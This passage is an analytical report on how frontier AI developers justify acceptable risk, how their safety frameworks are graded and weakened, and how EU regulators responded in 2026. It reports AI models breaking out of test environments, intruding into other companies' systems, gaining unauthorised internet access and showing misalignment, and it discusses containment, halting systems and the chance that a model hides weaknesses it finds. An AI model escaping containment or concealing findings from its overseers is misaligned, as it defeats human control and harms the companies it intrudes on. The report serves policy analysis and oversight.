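3. One developer's restraint may therefore leave the total risk almost unchanged.
4. Restraint is expensive, so a developer that practises it alone may fall behind.
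5. If careful developers fall behind, less careful ones will lead the field, which could make the world less safe.

The conclusion is that a developer should not go far beyond its competitors, and should seek rules that bind all of them.

Google writes in the overview of its framework that its own adoption of some safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Protection against theft is a clear example, because if three companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to steal only one.

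But safeguards can reduce the overall risk even if not every company adopts them. Suppose each of the three companies has a 10% chance of losing its model to thieves in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that thieves steal at least one model is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). If two of the companies cut their own chance to 1% and the third does nothing, the total falls by more than half, to about 12% (1 − 0.9 × 0.99²). The reduction would be smaller if thieves then concentrated on the third company.

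The claim that restraint leaves total risk unchanged is most convincing when the competitor has published its model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker for a closed model, since the competitor could add safeguards later. A company that had lowered its own requirements would then need to restore them, which OpenAI's provision does not explicitly require.

There is good evidence that restraint takes resources and weakens a developer's competitive position. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced monitoring in August 2026 that adds roughly 20% to the computing power its most capable models need. Constantin also reported that OpenAI later wrote that pausing training and testing in September had come "at a real competitive cost". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier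 AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

Yet OpenAI adopted the monitoring without waiting for its competitors. It had just discovered that one of its unreleased, unmonitored models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A company has its own reasons to prevent accidents like this, even when a competitor is careless. The argument for waiting is stronger for safeguards that mainly protect outsiders, such as a filter against biological weapons.

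The last premise is the hardest to test, and it is convenient for the companies that rely on it. Anthropic relied on it when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can reason the same way. If they all do, none of them will pause, even if each would prefer that they all paused.

### How small increases add up

Comparing each release with the current market can also hide how risk accumulates, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the example, the open-weight model has raised the annual chance of an attack to 10 in 10,000. Suppose ten developers now release unprotected models one after another, and each adds 1 in 10,000 by reaching a few attackers who could not use the earlier ones. The first release increases the total risk by 10%, while the tenth adds the same amount but increases the total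 by only about 5%.

Each developer could describe its marginal risk as low, and the later ones could do so more easily. Together, the developers would double the chance of an attack to 20 in 10,000 and add 1,000 expected deaths a year, slightly more than the open-weight model added by itself.

A developer could avoid this by also comparing the total risk with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does for its biological threshold. It would then have to recognise that the total was far above the 2021 level, even if its own contribution was small. This comparison would still count the risk added by earlier releases, though it would not show how much of the total the developer was responsible for reducing.

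Unilateral safeguards can also change what competitors do. When one company shows that a filter works without unacceptable drawbacks, others find it harder to claim that such filters are impractical, and anyone with a duty to maintain state-of-the-art safeguards has a higher standard to meet. The companies already borrow from one another's frameworks. In notes to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. This is evidence that procedures spread, but not that strong safeguards do, since weak ones could spread in the same way.

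### Common rules instead of matching

If no company wants to act alone, the natural solution is a rule for all of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the industry had to put competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among the laboratories, combined with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring and coordination easier. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

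Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

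Such an agreement would deal with the fear of falling behind, since every participant would have to stop at the same point. But as Constantin noted, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a way to check, each company would still have to guess whether the others were complying. An agreement would also come too late for dangerous open-weight models that people had already downloaded, so the question of marginal risk would remain.

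### Does any company promise to go below its own limit?

A company could counteract these pressures by promising to keep reducing a risk after finding it acceptable. None of the acceptance tests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have published requires this. OpenAI comes closest by saying it expects to "continuously improve our safeguards over time", but it does not promise this or specify how much improvement would be enough.

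Google is more explicit about the limits of its promises. Its framework covers only the safeguards "required to bring a model to an acceptable level of risk" at the relevant threshold. It adds that other considerations "may result in more stringent mitigations", so Google can do more but does not commit to it. Google also reports that it continually improves its security infrastructure in response to tests, but it does not tie this to any particular reduction in risk.

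Google's and OpenAI's frameworks therefore give them grounds to require less of themselves when a rival's safeguards are weak, but don't require them to adopt a better safeguard when a rival has shown that it works. Both companies have signed the EU Code, which requires them to keep their frameworks state of the art, so the AI Office could ask why they had lowered their requirements in response to a weaker rival but had not adopted a stronger rival's safeguards.

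## Has practice matched what the companies accepted?

Outsiders can read a company's safety framework but can rarely see how the company applies it, so most independent assessments have graded documents. There is less evidence about conduct, and much of it comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and the EU began to enforce its rules.

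### Had companies already adopted the Code's measures?

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft of the EU Code with what companies already said they did. They searched safety frameworks, model cards (developers' reports on individual models) and other public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the draft's sixteen safety commitments. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

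Five companies describe the measure in their own documents, so it is hard to call it "unworkable and infeasible", the words Joel Kaplan of Meta had used for an earlier draft.

But a relevant passage doesn't show compliance, and Stelling and colleagues did not claim that it does. The Code's third draft called for safeguards that were "proportionate and state-of-the-art" and that reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company can write something relevant to the first requirement by describing its filter, even if better filters exist, and to the second by promising to keep risks "within acceptable levels", even if it never names a level. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the Code's procedures were familiar than that companies met its standards.

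### How complete are the frameworks?

Stelling also led *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a much harder test by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% for any practice it did not mention, and less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

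The overall score is the average of four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic's was (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%, and OpenAI's was 33%. Anthropic leads because of its governance score, where it earned credit for features such as a dedicated risk officer. Without that area, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%.

The table sets some of these scores beside grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

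| Company | SaferAI, whole framework | SaferAI, defining tolerable risk | Index, frameworks | Index, risk assessment | Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | D | D- | F |

Every company did badly at defining the risk it would tolerate. None documented how it set its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice on it. Meta did best, mainly because it described the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, though that description doesn't specify how large a chance of each one it would accept.

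The frameworks were also weak on evidence that safeguards work. No company showed in advance that its safeguards against misuse would meet its own thresholds. Only OpenAI and G42 described having outsiders verify those safeguards, and neither committed to it. Companies were more specific about protecting models from theft, probably because they could borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. Amazon scored 74% on theft protection, with nearly three pages that named particular encryption standards. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "appropriate" security standards.

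SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best passage any competitor had written on each criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing anything. For risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerance, the equivalent score was only 39%. Requiring each company to match its best competitor would therefore improve acceptance criteria less than the rest of a framework, because no company has written good ones to copy.

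### What can the grades show?

SaferAI graded whether a framework contained a practice, not how good the practice was. A company could earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, and could lose marks for careful work it had not published. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since companies have had decades to develop risk management in nuclear power but only a few years in frontier AI. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

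The scores are also out of date. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with one that drops the commitment to pause unilaterally. Meta's newer framework includes example numerical limits for its safeguards, whereas none of the twelve frameworks SaferAI graded scored above 10% for such limits.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and the risk assessment grade covers tests that companies have carried out rather than promised. Anthropic did slightly better on its framework than on its testing, and the reverse was true of Google DeepMind. Readers cannot trace these differences to particular judgments, because reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. SaferAI, by contrast, published its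 reasoning for all 780 scores.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral examiner, but it did invite companies to supply non-public information through a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, and the other four companies did not.

Neither grading establishes whether a company's safeguards are state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which introduces a memo written with Oxford researchers, notes that the Act and the Code leave open what makes a practice state of the art, who must help decide, and how to settle competing claims. The memo proposes a process run by a broad group of experts.

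### Which promises did companies weaken?

Google DeepMind and xAI rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, which let the researchers compare the wording. Google DeepMind's changes came between versions 2.0 and 3.0, and xAI's came between February and August 2025.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google: revising a safety case | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
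| Google: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google: threshold for automated AI research | Progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | No commitment |
| xAI: warning law enforcement | "Immediately" | "We may notify" |

Each change makes it harder to catch the company breaking a commitment. If Google never revised a safety case after finding a new weakness, it would have broken the earlier commitment but probably not the later one. The companies may still be doing everything they did before. SaferAI complained that neither company explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had learned something or lowered its standards.

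Anthropic explained its reasons when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and SaferAI cited this as a better way to change a framework. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's explanation lets readers judge its reasons, but its commitment is still weaker than it was.

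Anthropic disputes that it has retreated. It said in August that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement is about its intentions, and the company could be sincere about them while promising less.

### Which promises can outsiders check?

A few promises were specific enough to check against what the companies did. At the time of SaferAI's study, six companies that had made the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had not published the frameworks they had promised. Mistral had signed the EU Code by then. Mistral ranked last of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index, and the reviewers told it to publish a full framework. The Code's safety chapter may not apply to Mistral's models, so this does not prove that Mistral has breached the Code.

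xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, SaferAI found. The company's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published the following month, no longer had those thresholds. Since they were only in a draft, xAI had not broken a rule in force. But a threshold is of little use if a company can remove it once a model has crossed it.

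OpenAI provides the best example of a company keeping its promise. In its Preparedness Framework, it committed to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capability until the model had adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it judged that Astra, then unreleased, presented a critical cybersecurity risk and announced a two-week pause. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. The company said the measures were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face intrusion, though the incident had made the work more urgent.

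The pause covered only some of OpenAI's work, so it may have been narrower than the word "halt" suggests. Still, OpenAI lost time and computing power because of it. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence only up to 3 June, had listed OpenAI among the companies backing away from pauses. A company can behave more cautiously even as it weakens its written pledges, and graders who rely on the pledges will miss this.

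### How did Anthropic and OpenAI justify going ahead?

In the same month, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios also reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause.

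Anthropic claimed that its safeguards made its models safe enough to keep working on, not that the models were harmless, so its argument is about residual risk. The conclusion is only as reliable as the condition introduced by "as long as".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model carries a 1-in-100 annual chance of disaster without safeguards and a 1-in-100,000 chance with safeguards that work. If the developer is 99% sure that they work, the overall chance is

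0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000. That is eleven times the risk with working safeguards, and nine-tenths of it comes from the 1% chance that the developer is wrong about them. A long report can present a great deal of evidence about how the safeguards perform in tests and still leave this last figure to judgment.

Anthropic had recent reason to consider that figure. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. At least one barrier between a model and the outside world therefore failed, but the incidents do not show that the safeguards on Anthropic's released models fail, since a test may be designed to bring out abilities that a released model would not be allowed to use.

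Anthropic's February decision that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research also depended partly on subjective assessments, as the company admitted. A finding that a model is below a threshold can matter even more than one about safeguards, because the developer may then not need the stronger safeguards at all.

OpenAI's decisions about Astra also combined evidence with judgment. The company treated its uncertainty about the model's cyber capabilities as a reason for more protection. But it later released Astra, so it must have concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Its framework sets no probability of harm that would have ruled out the release.

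The two companies' responses in August are hard to compare. Anthropic's models may have been safer than OpenAI's. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The companies may instead have faced similar risks but tolerated different amounts. A proposed common scale for risk tiers might have helped outsiders tell which explanation was right, but the drafters of the EU Code removed it.

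### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time suspending both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its account from November, the company described several changes:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.
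- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The first change is the easiest to evaluate, because it removes the route the model used. The other two depend on noticing a problem. The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so if it took an hour to detect an intrusion, the stopping time would add about 1% to the delay. Using strong models to look for weaknesses is sensible, since they may find gaps that people miss, but a misaligned model might not report everything it finds, so OpenAI needs some other check on the results.

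This pause resembles the EU Code's procedure for a risk that is no longer acceptable, except that OpenAI stopped in response to an incident, and a limit set in advance is supposed to make a developer stop before one occurs.

OpenAI also introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff. In July the Future of Life Institute had recommended almost exactly this review, asking OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model was widely used inside the company. No public evidence shows that the recommendation caused the change.

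The review also fills a gap in the framework that OpenAI publishes to meet its legal duties. The framework's risk process applies to models OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The trouble in 2026 began with models available only inside the company. Unless OpenAI adds the new procedures to its published framework, they will remain voluntary, and California will not be able to enforce them under SB 53.

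### What has the EU asked?

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that just before then, the Commission named loss of control and "cyber offense" among the systemic risks the rules cover. The summer's incidents fit both descriptions. Officials quoted by Euronext said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly.

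The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The office titled each one a "Simple request for information", though Mätzler writes that they were not so simple. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could matter as much as the requests, because an employee may know that a company skipped a test even if the company's written answer would not reveal it.

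By October the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate requests about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relied on reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

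A Commission spokesperson later gave more detail about what it wanted to know, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised:

- how many incidents had happened
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor

None of the publicly described questions is about what level of risk the companies consider acceptable, or why they had judged the risk of these tests acceptable beforehand. The question about changes to risk assessment comes closest, but a company could answer it by describing new tests and extra monitoring without stating a limit. The office also sent additional questions about Article 55 to providers of models with systemic risk. Those may go further, but their wording is not public.

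The Commission has not announced any finding or fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

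An investigation would have to address the Act's research exemption. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers have contested the law's reach.

The companies' best argument is that the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If the models involved were unreleased and being tested, the duties in Article 55 might not yet have applied.

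The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, wording that would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would be a way to apply the Act without claiming that it regulates research in general. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU Code, agreeing to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The Code cannot extend the law, but having signed it, the companies would find it awkward to argue that development was outside the AI Office's authority.

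Timing may be another obstacle, because both companies disclosed their incidents in July and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The companies' duties had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could more easily defend a case about how they have assessed and contained their models since August than one about the original intrusions.

If the exemption covers these tests, any developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable will face legal scrutiny mainly when the developer releases a model. A dangerous model can do harm months before then.

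Even if the Act is read broadly, the AI Office would still depend on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and two other organisations complained that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results, and to follow up its requests with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.
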